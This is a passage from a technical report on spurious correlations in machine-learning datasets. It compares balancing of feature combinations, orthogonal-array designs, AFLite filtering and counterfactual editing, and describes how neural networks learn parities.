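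The effective sample size describes averages, so the advantage of reweighting over subsampling in the table may not hold for neural networks. A large network may fit every training example perfectly, in which case the example weights make little difference to what it learns. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose subsampling in *CLIP the Bias* because earlier studies had found that it tends to work better. They add that example weights may still matter when a model sees billions of examples only a few times each.

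Subsampling can remove too much data, though. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes an experiment on tissue images in which the hospital was the spurious feature and the rarer class had only 100 examples. Cutting the larger class to the same size gave the lowest average accuracy across groups. Keeping moderately more images of the larger class helped, presumably because the network learned better features from the extra images, but a ratio of 30 to 1 hurt.

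Real groups can be as uneven as the invented ones. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, models often learn to predict blond hair from gender. According to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Subsampling all four combinations of gender and hair colour to that size would leave 5,548 images, or 3.4%. Giving the four groups equal total weight instead would keep every image, but the effective sample size would be below 16 times the smallest group, or about 22,000. Adding another attribute can make the groups still more uneven. *MIFair* (2026) reports that CelebA has hundreds of times more women without the label "chubby" than women with it.

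Some researchers duplicate examples in small cells. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) did this with data for predicting reoffending, repeating people's records until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity had at least 30 entries. This made the predictions more consistent across ages. But duplication is a form of reweighting and adds no new people, so all 30 entries in a cell could describe the same person.

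### Designed data are cheaper

If the curator can choose the features of every example, balance needs surprisingly few examples. Here are eight, with three features and the label y = a XOR b XOR c:

| a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label is independent of each feature alone and of each pair, but all three features together determine it, as in the earlier example of "not", "good" and a sarcastic tone.

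The table is an orthogonal array of strength 3, meaning that any three of its columns contain every combination of values equally often. If one column of an array of strength t is the label, the label is independent of any t − 1 features.

Balancing the label across every pair of the 3,866 SNLI words would take at most 8,192 rows. *Row-column factorial designs with strength at least 2* (2022) cites a result that a strength-3 array with 4m yes-or-no columns and 8m rows exists exactly when there is a Hadamard matrix of order 4m. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. There is one of order 4,096, so 8,192 rows are enough for up to 4,096 columns, and the words and a two-valued label need only 3,867. Each of the 29.9 million pair cells would then contain 2,048 examples, half with each label.

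This saving in data leaves triples of words unbalanced. With the standard construction of this array, more than 2.3 million triples each determine the label perfectly, as a, b and c do in the small table, because for any two words there is usually a third whose column completes such a parity. A curator who checked each word and each pair would find exact balance, but a model could score 100% using any one of these triples.

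In the small table, the three features together must predict the label perfectly. With one example of each of the eight possible inputs, only parity and its opposite balance every pair. Balancing the triple as well would take a second copy of every row with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn, as in the earlier XOR table. Balancing every combination of k features with few examples can therefore leave a combination of k + 1 features that predicts the label perfectly. This is harmless if the predictive combination is the intended task, and a designer who knows the task can arrange the columns so that it is.

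To make the label independent of triples as well, the array needs strength 4. C. R. Rao proved a lower bound on the number of rows in 1947. In the form that *Hadamard matrices related to the projective planes* (2022) gives, an array of strength 4 with c yes-or-no columns needs at least

1 + c + C(c, 2)

rows. For 3,866 words and a label, that is 7.5 million, over 900 times as many as for pairs. The minimum may be higher, since the review *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) describes another bound, computed by linear programming, that is always at least as strong.

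A random design avoids the perfect triples and nearly balances the dataset at several orders, though it doesn't exactly balance any of them. If the designer sets every irrelevant feature by a coin flip, then with 8,192 examples the largest chance correlation between the label and the parity of any pair should be about 0.06. For triples it should be about 0.08, which means the parity agrees with the label 54% of the time.

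Neither design works for ordinary sentences, because each example would have to contain about half of the 3,866 words, but an SNLI example has perhaps 20. Designed data works for features that someone can set independently, such as the background of a composite image or the options in a template.

### What balancing several attributes has cost

Alavi tested what happens when cells are nearly empty. The task was to distinguish cats from dogs, using 8,000 training images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training images in which all four shortcuts pointed to the wrong label was 0.05, so the training set probably contained none.

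The table shows worst-group accuracy, where the groups are the 16 patterns of shortcuts that agree or disagree with the label:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% |
| JTT, which repeats examples a first model got wrong | 0.2% |
| GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss | 34.4% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data | 43.6% |
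| Setting all four shortcuts at random in every image | 70.9% |

JTT, GroupDRO and DFR had group labels but few examples to work with. A program had drawn the shortcuts, so Alavi could redraw them at random without changing the animal and fill every cell with examples. The resulting accuracy is close to the ceiling of about 73% that the animals alone support in this small dataset. Ordinary training reached 99.2% on images where the shortcuts worked as in training, so balancing this data loses a lot of accuracy if the shortcuts keep working.

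Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water and added a watermark to some of them. Randomising only one of these two shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy but lowered accuracy on other groups. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, because the network could no longer use the background to offset the watermark. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%.

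Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, compared balancing four groups with balancing eight. In one of their datasets, the label is whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the attributes are the patient's sex and whether there is a pacemaker. They selected images so that the pacemaker agreed with the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. The effective sample sizes and the middle row of this table follow from those proportions:

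| Weights | Pacemaker agrees with label, first sex | Second sex | Both together | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Four groups balanced (pacemaker and label) | 73% | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Eight groups balanced (pacemaker, sex and label) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 29% |

Balancing four groups stops the pacemaker from predicting the label on its own, but the pacemaker still predicts the label once the patient's sex is known. With the proportions Alloula and colleagues use, sex alone also leaves the label at 50/50, so only sex and pacemaker together predict it. The paper nevertheless describes the remaining correlation as one between the second attribute and the label.

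Removing that pair shrinks the effective sample by another third, for little benefit. Across the two training methods that used these groups to rebalance the data, accuracy for the worse-off value of the second attribute was 70.5% without balancing, 77.9% with four groups and 79.2% with eight. The difference between four and eight groups is within the variation between training runs. Balancing sex and label while ignoring the pacemaker gave 69.9%, even though the accuracy gap had appeared between the sexes. Choosing the right attribute to balance mattered much more than adding another one. Needing images in all eight groups also limited the size of the datasets.

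These results assume that the cells should be filled. Schrouff and colleagues advise against joint balancing as a default, because whether it makes a model more robust depends on what causes the correlations.

### Tolerances and restricted balance

Most of the data loss comes from going from near balance to exact balance. In the example with a 95/5 split, accepting 60/40 instead of 50/50 leaves 28% of the sample instead of 19%. With three features, it leaves 2.2% instead of 0.7%. But small imbalances combine to make the label more predictable. If three independent features each agree with the label 60% of the time, then when all three point to the same label, they are right 77% of the time.

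Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built tolerances into a method for balancing the data behind CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each attribute and label, their algorithm looks for weights q with

| mean of q · (s − π) · y | ≤ ε

Here s is 1 if the example has the attribute and 0 otherwise, π is the share of examples that should have it, and y is 1 if the label applies. A similar limit keeps the attribute's overall share close to π. If no weights meet all the limits, the algorithm allows violations but penalizes each one. It also keeps the weights as equal as possible.

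Researchers balancing gender against occupations could keep 90% of the data and still meet their constraints, but they balanced each attribute against each occupation separately, not combinations of attributes. When they also balanced gender against related items such as "computer" and "briefcase", the trained models linked gender to occupations more strongly than without the extra constraints. They suspect that the constraints compete when the data can't satisfy all of them.

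Balancing made the model better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with captions, because it removed many images of people. With a newer model and better-filtered data, balancing hurt neither task.

A curator can also balance only some of the combinations. CivilComments labels online comments for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, and crossing all these labels would give 512 cells. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) follows earlier work in using a more manageable 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a toxicity label. A comment that mentions both "black" and "female" counts towards each identity's group, but no group covers the two together, so the pair can remain predictive.

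Balancing only single features can create a new pattern. In the example with three features that each agree with the label 95% of the time, the most even weights that balance each feature separately leave an effective sample size of 2.9% of the original, four times as much as balancing all three together. These weights are zero for the 86% of examples where all three features agree with the label, so whenever the three features point to the same label in the weighted data, the correct label is the other one.

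Another way to choose which pairs to balance is by frequency. By the earlier estimate, SNLI contains about 95 million occurrences of word pairs, so at most 950,000 pairs can occur 100 times or more, and at most 95,000 can occur 1,000 times or more. The real numbers are probably much lower. Frequent pairs are also easier to balance, since they are more likely to occur with every label. The remaining rare pairs are individually unimportant, but together they may cover a large part of the data.

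It may also be enough to balance the shortcuts a model relies on most. In Alavi's simplified linear model, a feature that agrees with the label with probability p has a strength of log(p / (1 − p)). The model classifies every group correctly if the core feature is stronger than all the unbalanced shortcuts combined. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, a strength of 2.20, and three shortcuts agree 95%, 80% and 60% of the time, with strengths of 2.94, 1.39 and 0.41. Balancing the strongest shortcut leaves a combined strength of 1.80, which is less than 2.20, so the other two don't need balancing. The rule assumes that the shortcuts are independent of each other given the label. A predictive parity would have to count as a separate shortcut, so someone would have to find it before applying the rule.

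### Sharing strength across cells

Pollsters have the same shortage of data when they weight respondents. They aim to match the electorate's mix of traits rather than split labels evenly, but the cells and weights work the same way. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a poll of 2,062 people before the 2016 US presidential election. Crossing eight traits, including education, race and region, gave 12,347 combinations. The cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

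The usual remedy, called raking, matches each trait separately and ignores combinations. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead match each trait exactly and combinations approximately. Their method chooses weights that minimise

Σₖ (1/λₖ) · (imbalance at order k)² + Σ wᵢ²

where k runs over the higher orders. A small λₖ makes balance at that order a priority, and the sum of squared weights keeps the effective sample size from falling too far. The method shares strength across cells because it measures imbalance over groups of cells with traits in common. If there is no respondent for a detailed combination of education, race, region and age, people who match on education, race and region can still help to represent it.

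Raking left an effective sample of 1,431 people. Approximately balancing combinations of up to six traits reduced it to 1,099 but achieved 95% of the possible improvement in balance over raking. Achieving the remaining 5% would have reduced the effective sample by roughly another 250 people.

In simulations based on the poll, balancing pairs of traits removed enough bias from the estimates to make up for the noisier weights. Balancing triples and groups of four also reduced the bias, but the extra noise outweighed the gain.

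## Removing combinations without listing them: filtering and edited examples

Balancing works only on features and combinations that a curator has listed, and a dataset with thousands of different words has millions of possible word pairs. Filtering and editing don't need such a list. A filter removes examples that a simple model predicts too easily, whatever the reason. An editor changes an example slightly and relabels it if necessary, so that the features that stayed the same can't explain a change in the label.

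### How AFLite works

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the ideal it approximates: the subset of at least n examples whose labels are hardest to predict from a given representation. There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes examples step by step:

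1. Fine-tune a language model, such as RoBERTa, on a small part of the data and set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that stays fixed from then on.
3. Train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the embeddings, and have each one predict the labels of the examples it didn't see.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
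5. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, skipping any with a score below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced the method with 64 classifiers per round, k = 500 and τ = 0.75.

Suppose the embedding contains one spurious feature, which agrees with the label in 9,500 of 10,000 examples. Every classifier predicts from that feature, so the agreeing examples score 1 and the exceptions score 0. Each round removes 500 agreeing examples. After 18 rounds, 500 agreeing examples and 500 exceptions remain, so the classifiers do no better than chance and the filter stops. Subsampling would also have left 500 of each, but someone would have had to identify the feature first.

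### Which combinations it can catch

A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, so it can't compute the parity of two of them. If the embeddings of the four short reviews recorded only whether "not" and "good" appear, the classifiers would do no better than chance and AFLite would remove nothing. But if RoBERTa had already computed "exactly one of *not* and *good*" and stored the result as one of the numbers, the classifiers could predict every review's label.

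AFLite can therefore detect a combination of any order if the fine-tuned model represents it in a form that a linear classifier can use. It misses combinations that the model didn't learn from the small part of the data used in step 1, or that only a stronger model would learn.

In this example the combination is the task, and AFLite would remove it as readily as a shortcut, because the method measures how easy an example is, not whether it is easy for a bad reason. Le Bras and colleagues tested it on points arranged in concentric circles, where the label is the circle a point belongs to. A straight line can't separate the circles, but the researchers gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the label to a linear model. After AFLite removed many of these points, a linear model did badly but a non-linear one could still learn the circles.

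That test suits AFLite because the shortcut was linear and the task wasn't. If the task were linear and the shortcut weren't, AFLite would remove the examples that show the task and keep those that show the shortcut.

### What filtering did to benchmarks

On SNLI, AFLite with RoBERTa embeddings cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. When trained on a random 92,000 examples instead, it scored 88.3%. Filtering also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from over 90% to 66.2% on MNLI and to 77.7% on QNLI. On the ImageNet photograph dataset, the best network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

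Removing shortcuts explains only part of the lost accuracy. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter kept a larger share of examples that are ambiguous, mislabeled or difficult. It also left some shortcuts in the data. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% after, still well above the one-third expected by chance, although uneven labels in the filtered data could explain part of the gap.

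Whether models learn better from filtered data is a separate matter. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 SNLI examples and tested it on the HANS examples where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. The columns are three ways in which the hypothesis can reuse the premise's words:

| Training data | Any order | Unbroken stretch | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
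| All 550,000 examples | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Filtering helped here even though it discarded two thirds of the data. It made little difference on most of the other language tests. On unusual photographs, it cut the network's score by about half, from 20.6% after training on the full set to 10.4%, though training on an equally large random set gave only 8.5%.

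Gardner and colleagues studied how a different filter affects single words. The filter keeps "ambiguous" examples, those on which a model's confidence varies most during training. In SNLI, far fewer words were significantly associated with a label among these examples than in a random sample of the same size. The researchers didn't repeat the count for pairs of words. They also warn that filtering can remove a feature almost entirely when nearly all its examples are biased, as with "nobody".

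### A parity in WinoGrande

WinoGrande is the clearest case of AFLite finding a higher-order combination. Each problem is a sentence with a blank and two options to fill it. People wrote the problems in pairs, called twins, in which changing a word switches the answer. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds the ___ "exciting", where the answer is balls, or "dull", where the answer is blocks.

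AFLite removed this pair, along with others where the answer is the option whose description matches the final word in sentiment. The answer in these pairs depends on the parity of two features, whether the sentence is favourable about the first option and whether the final word is favourable. Neither feature predicts the answer alone, so a filter based on single words did little. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how far apart the two answers lay along the main direction of the embeddings. The distance (a KL divergence) was 2.53 originally, 2.42 after filtering by single words and 0.12 after AFLite. AFLite used the same embeddings to choose examples, so some of its advantage comes from being measured on them.

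It is debatable whether the pattern is spurious. Knowing that people enjoy exciting things is common sense, but a model could match favourable words without using any facts about monkeys or blocks.

Filtering also undid some of the balance that twins provide. When both twins are in the dataset, every word they share, and every combination of those words, occurs equally often with each answer. AFLite kept 12,282 of about 47,000 problems and often removed only one twin, so about a third of the remaining problems had no twin and lost this guarantee.

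The best model in 2019 scored 79.1% on the filtered problems, compared with 94.0% for people. Later models closed that gap, as they did on HellaSWAG, a dataset built with an earlier kind of adversarial filtering. These models may have used combinations that the filter's embeddings didn't expose, or they may have been better at the task.

### Unfairness to the model used as the filter

A filtered test set can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the test examples of four language tasks, using each of 18 models in turn to produce the embeddings. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

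Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. However, almost every model dropped in the ranking, often by several places, when it was tested on a set filtered with its own embeddings, and none rose. Two copies of a model trained on different data evidently share many mistakes, and the filter selects the examples that cause them.

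The rankings also depended on which other model did the filtering. Part of this is noise, because all the models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI, so a few examples can change the order. But stronger filters also kept more examples that human annotators had disagreed on, so some of the remaining differences may depend on doubtful labels. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it. They also suggest filtering with several models at once, but note that this wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels.

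### Changing an example and relabelling it

Editing adds examples instead of removing them. Gardner and colleagues describe drawing an example at random, changing it a little, having a person label the result, and adding it to a new dataset. They then ask when single features stop predicting the label in the edited examples.

Take a word that goes with the label + in a share p of the original examples containing it. Let s be the edit sensitivity, the probability that an edit changes the label. Let w be the share of edited examples with the word whose originals also had it. If originals without the word are evenly split, and label changes don't depend on the word, then the share of + among edited examples with the word is

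1/2 + w · (1 − 2s) · (p − 1/2)

This equals 1/2 in three cases: the word was unbiased to begin with (p = 1/2), the edits change the label half the time (s = 1/2), or every edit adds or removes the word (w = 0). Gardner and colleagues prove corresponding conditions under similar assumptions. They dismiss the last option as impractical because it would mean adding every missing word to every text, so they recommend changing the label about half the time.

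They compared this with two sets of edits from an earlier project. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no words in the edited questions were significantly biased. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews looked about as biased as the originals.

The IMDb edits are more useful than this suggests, because the best value of s depends on whether the originals stay in the dataset. Suppose 80% of the original reviews containing a word are positive. If edits always change the label but keep the word, 20% of the edited copies are positive, and the originals and copies together are 50% positive. If edits change the label only half the time, the copies are 50% positive, but the two sets together are 65% positive.

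All of this assumes that label changes are unrelated to which words the editor changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, because people naturally change the words that determine the label.

### What editing one feature does to pairs

The effect on combinations depends on whether the edit preserves the label. Recall that the mean label in a cell can be written as

c₀ + c₁A + c₂B + c₃AB

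where A and B are 1 or −1. Suppose A is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark, and an editor sets it by coin flip in every example while keeping the labels. A then carries no information, alone or with B, so both c₁ and c₃ become zero. If the shortcut was a parity of A and B, it is gone, even if nobody knew that B was involved. In the conjunction table from the beginning of the report, the pair's extra effect also disappears, but B still predicts the label two times in three because c₂ remains.

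Randomising one feature also removes every higher-order combination that depends on it, which takes far less data than balancing each combination separately. But the edit must preserve the label. Randomising "not" in reviews while keeping the old labels would make many of those labels wrong.

Edits that change the label do the reverse. If each original stays in the dataset beside an edited copy with the opposite label, every unedited feature and every combination of unedited features appears equally often with each label. Only combinations that include an edited feature can still predict the label. For example, replacing "very" with "not" in "very good" (+) and "very bad" (−) and flipping the labels adds "not good" (−) and "not bad" (+), which completes the four short reviews. "Good" alone no longer predicts the label, but "not" and "good" together correctly predict a negative one.

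The remaining combinations can also be spurious if editors have habits. Suppose they add "not" to reverse favourable pizza reviews ("not good") and unfavourable sushi reviews ("not bad"), and reverse all the others by replacing the adjective. "Not" then appears equally often with each label, and so does "pizza". But "not" and "pizza" together always go with an unfavourable label, which a check of single words would miss.

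Editing examples can also reveal that a model relies on the parity of two features, because changing either one reverses its prediction. Counting labels for each feature would miss the parity, since neither feature correlates with the label on its own.

### Edits that made other correlations worse

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied what happens when editors change only some of the features that matter. They began with a linear model with core and spurious features. If label-changing edits change all the core features, training on the originals and edits together recovers the ideal model, which ignores the spurious features. If the edits change only some core features, the rest look spurious because they stay the same while the label changes. In one version of the model, edits do more harm than good when they cover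 less than about 77% of the core signal.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives a small example. "The book is good" (+) is edited to "The book is not good" (−), and "The movie is boring" (−) to "The movie is fascinating" (+). A model that counts single words and is trained on all four sentences gives no weight to "book" or "movie", which is the purpose of the edits. It also gives no weight to "good", because that word now helps only in combination with "not".

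Joshi and He looked for the same effect in RoBERTa. They sorted human edits of SNLI by type and trained on 700 originals and their 700 edited copies, or on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit:

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
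| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped with examples of that type but hurt with the other types shown here. Edits that replaced whole phrases, a broader category, did better on several types. Mixing more types also improved accuracy on MNLI when the amount of data stayed the same. But with all the types and larger training sets, RoBERTa reached only 70.0% on MNLI after training on edited data, compared with 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data.

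The edits also strengthened two known biases. In He's figures, contradictions rose from 52% to 66% of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis. Entailments rose from 66% to 77% of the examples where the premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words. Counting words in one sentence wouldn't reveal the second increase, because word overlap depends on both sentences.

Models apparently learned the stronger negation bias. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary data and 55.7% with edited data. Both figures varied by about four points between runs.

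Later evidence supports the advice to vary the edits more than it supports the edits themselves. In a 2026 experiment, Alavi trained a model on MNLI with label-preserving rewrites. Using all 12 kinds of rewrite raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, slightly more than using only the kinds that automatic methods had selected.

### Fixing one shortcut and worsening another

Unedited features can also cause trouble when they are shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each independently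 match the car's type in 95% of training images.

Both cues match the label in 90.25% of the images, only the background doesn't match in 4.75%, only the object doesn't match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports 8,000 training images, so the last group has only about 20. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects this group, so Li and colleagues also measure how far accuracy drops when only the background doesn't match, only the object doesn't match, or neither does.

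In Alavi's rerun, worst-group accuracy improved while another measure got worse, which is why the separate measures matter. With ordinary training, accuracy dropped by 8.3 points when only the background was misleading and by 10.1 when only the object was. JTT, which repeats examples a first model got wrong, closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points, even though it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, a 2024 comparison, reports a rise in worst-group accuracy from 28.4% to 55.8%.

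Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A version trained to rely less on texture gained 52 points on cartons, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark than the standard one did.

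This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 12-point difference amounts to six of the 50 carton images, and the watermark lowered overall accuracy less in the second network (17.3 points) than in the first (26.7 points).

Li and colleagues' remedy changes each shortcut in the training images, which requires knowing what the shortcuts are. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests for known shortcuts can't show whether a model has switched to an unknown one. *MiMu* (2025) still described the effect of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

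### When edits cover only some shortcuts

Alavi's analysis from November 2026 offers a partial explanation. It assumes a linear model, a core feature and several shortcuts that are independent of each other once the label is known. Edits randomise some of the shortcuts in every training example. As before, a feature that agrees with the label with probability p has strength log(p / (1 − p)). A group's margin is

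core strength + strengths of unedited shortcuts that point to the right label − strengths of unedited shortcuts that mislead

and the model classifies the group correctly exactly when the margin is positive.

In one of Alavi's simulated cases, the core agrees with the label 80% of the time and the three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. These are the margins:

| Which shortcuts mislead | No edits | First randomised | First and second randomised |
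|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Only the second | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Randomising the first shortcut makes the model fail when only the second misleads, because the first no longer outweighs it. The model relies on the second shortcut no more than before. In general, randomising a shortcut of strength S makes the model fail on a group where that shortcut was helping if the group's margin was positive but no larger than S. The lowest margin still rises with every shortcut randomised, so worst-group accuracy never falls in this model.

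So a widening gap doesn't by itself show that a network relies more on the other shortcut, which is what the name Whac-A-Mole implies. Real networks could still do so, especially with methods like JTT that reweight examples rather than edit them.

Image networks mostly followed the rule. In the experiment with cats, dogs and four added shortcuts, Alavi compared accuracy before and after randomising one more shortcut, for every group and every starting point. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. However, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average in groups where edits had already dealt with every misleading shortcut, although the rule predicted no change there. Alavi attributes this drop to animals the network couldn't recognise, which the remaining shortcuts had helped it classify.

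When there were eight shortcuts, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on groups where only the other four could mislead the network. Editing some shortcuts therefore didn't teach the network to ignore shortcuts in general.

### Finding shortcuts that hide each other

Having several shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. Suppose the core has strength 1 and two shortcuts have strength 0.8 each. When all three agree, the margin is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut reduces the margin to 1, so the prediction doesn't change, but reversing both reduces it to −0.6 and the model is wrong. A test that edits one shortcut at a time and checks only the predicted label would miss both shortcuts. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, such a test found none of them in three of five runs. Measuring how much each edit changed the network's score found all eight.

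Alavi builds this test into a procedure called PEEL. It tries candidate edits, keeps those that change the score more than irrelevant edits do, checks a sample for wrong labels, retrains the network and repeats. In one version, language models propose the candidates by comparing examples the network gets wrong with examples it gets right with high confidence.

On UrbanCars, that version reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that uses group labels. But it could use the benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects. With edits made by an image generator, its accuracy fell to 72.0%. Across the benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Alavi concludes that making the edits is now a bigger obstacle than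 finding the shortcuts.

PEEL also calculates an upper limit on the network's error after edits like those it has tested. The limit covers one edit at a time, so it doesn't apply when two shortcuts change together.

### When the edits are wrong

The tolerance for bad edits described earlier, 12.5% in that example, shrinks when one class is rarer. In the bird photographs with two shortcuts, only about a fifth of the images were in the smaller class. Alavi had predicted that a network trained with randomised backgrounds would tolerate 10% bad edits, in which the bird had changed but the label hadn't, but 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. A formula that accounts for the rarer class gives a limit of 3%, though Alavi derived it after seeing the result. With both shortcuts randomised, the corrected limit is 21%.

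Clean training data can make bad edits more harmful. If the core and an unedited shortcut both agree with the label in every genuine example, a bad edit is the only example in which they disagree, and its label matches the shortcut. A linear model trained until it fits every example can then learn to ignore the core entirely. In a simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits, as would a single genuine example in which the shortcut disagreed with the label.

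The theory doesn't cover parities, which a linear model can't represent. Randomising either feature would still remove a spurious parity, and PEEL's test could detect whether a network uses one by editing either feature. But a person or program would first have to propose editing that feature, and its label counts give no reason to suspect it.

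## Which combinations neural networks learn, and how that affects generalisation

A combination that remains in a dataset after balancing, filtering and editing does harm only if a network learns it. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which uses each batch of examples to adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. How fast a network learns a combination depends less on how many features it has than on whether smaller parts of it also predict the label.

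### Why parities are hard to find

As before, each feature and the label y are either 1 or −1. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the sum is positive. If the untrained network outputs zero, the gradient for the neuron's weight on feature xⱼ is proportional to the average of y·xⱼ over the examples that switch the neuron on.

When y is a parity of k features and xⱼ is one of them, y·xⱼ is the parity of the other k − 1. When xⱼ is irrelevant, y·xⱼ is a parity of k + 1 features. A neuron with equal weights takes a majority vote of all the features, and a majority vote is almost unrelated to any particular parity. For 101 evenly split, independent features, the sizes of the gradients are:

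| Label | Relevant feature | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Parity of two | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Parity of four | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |

Training estimates these averages from a limited number of examples, which introduces noise. The noise shrinks to the size of the relevant gradient after about 300 examples for the parity of two and about 3 million for the parity of four.

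If the label is the parity of four features, a parity of three of them and one wrong feature has zero correlation with the label, just like a parity of four wrong features. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a lower bound that follows from this. To learn a parity of k out of n features with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of computational steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k, even though about k·log n examples contain enough information to identify the right features.

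Neural networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, most with two layers, on parities of two to four features out of 10, 20 or 30. For every setup, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

Barak and colleagues conclude that tiny gradients gradually strengthen the right weights while the loss hardly changes. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't learning a parity. The results don't fit a lucky random search, even though training looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million runs of one setup, none finished much earlier than usual. The time needed also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw.

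### Staircases and leaps

A label is much easier to learn when it also correlates with parts of the combination. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of the same three features:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first is a pure parity, and the second is a staircase, in which each term adds one feature to those before it. In the staircase, the network can learn x₁ from the correlation between x₁ and the output. Learning x₁ then makes x₂ easier to find, and so on. Abbe and colleagues prove that two-layer networks with a standard scaling can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to d, the total number of features.

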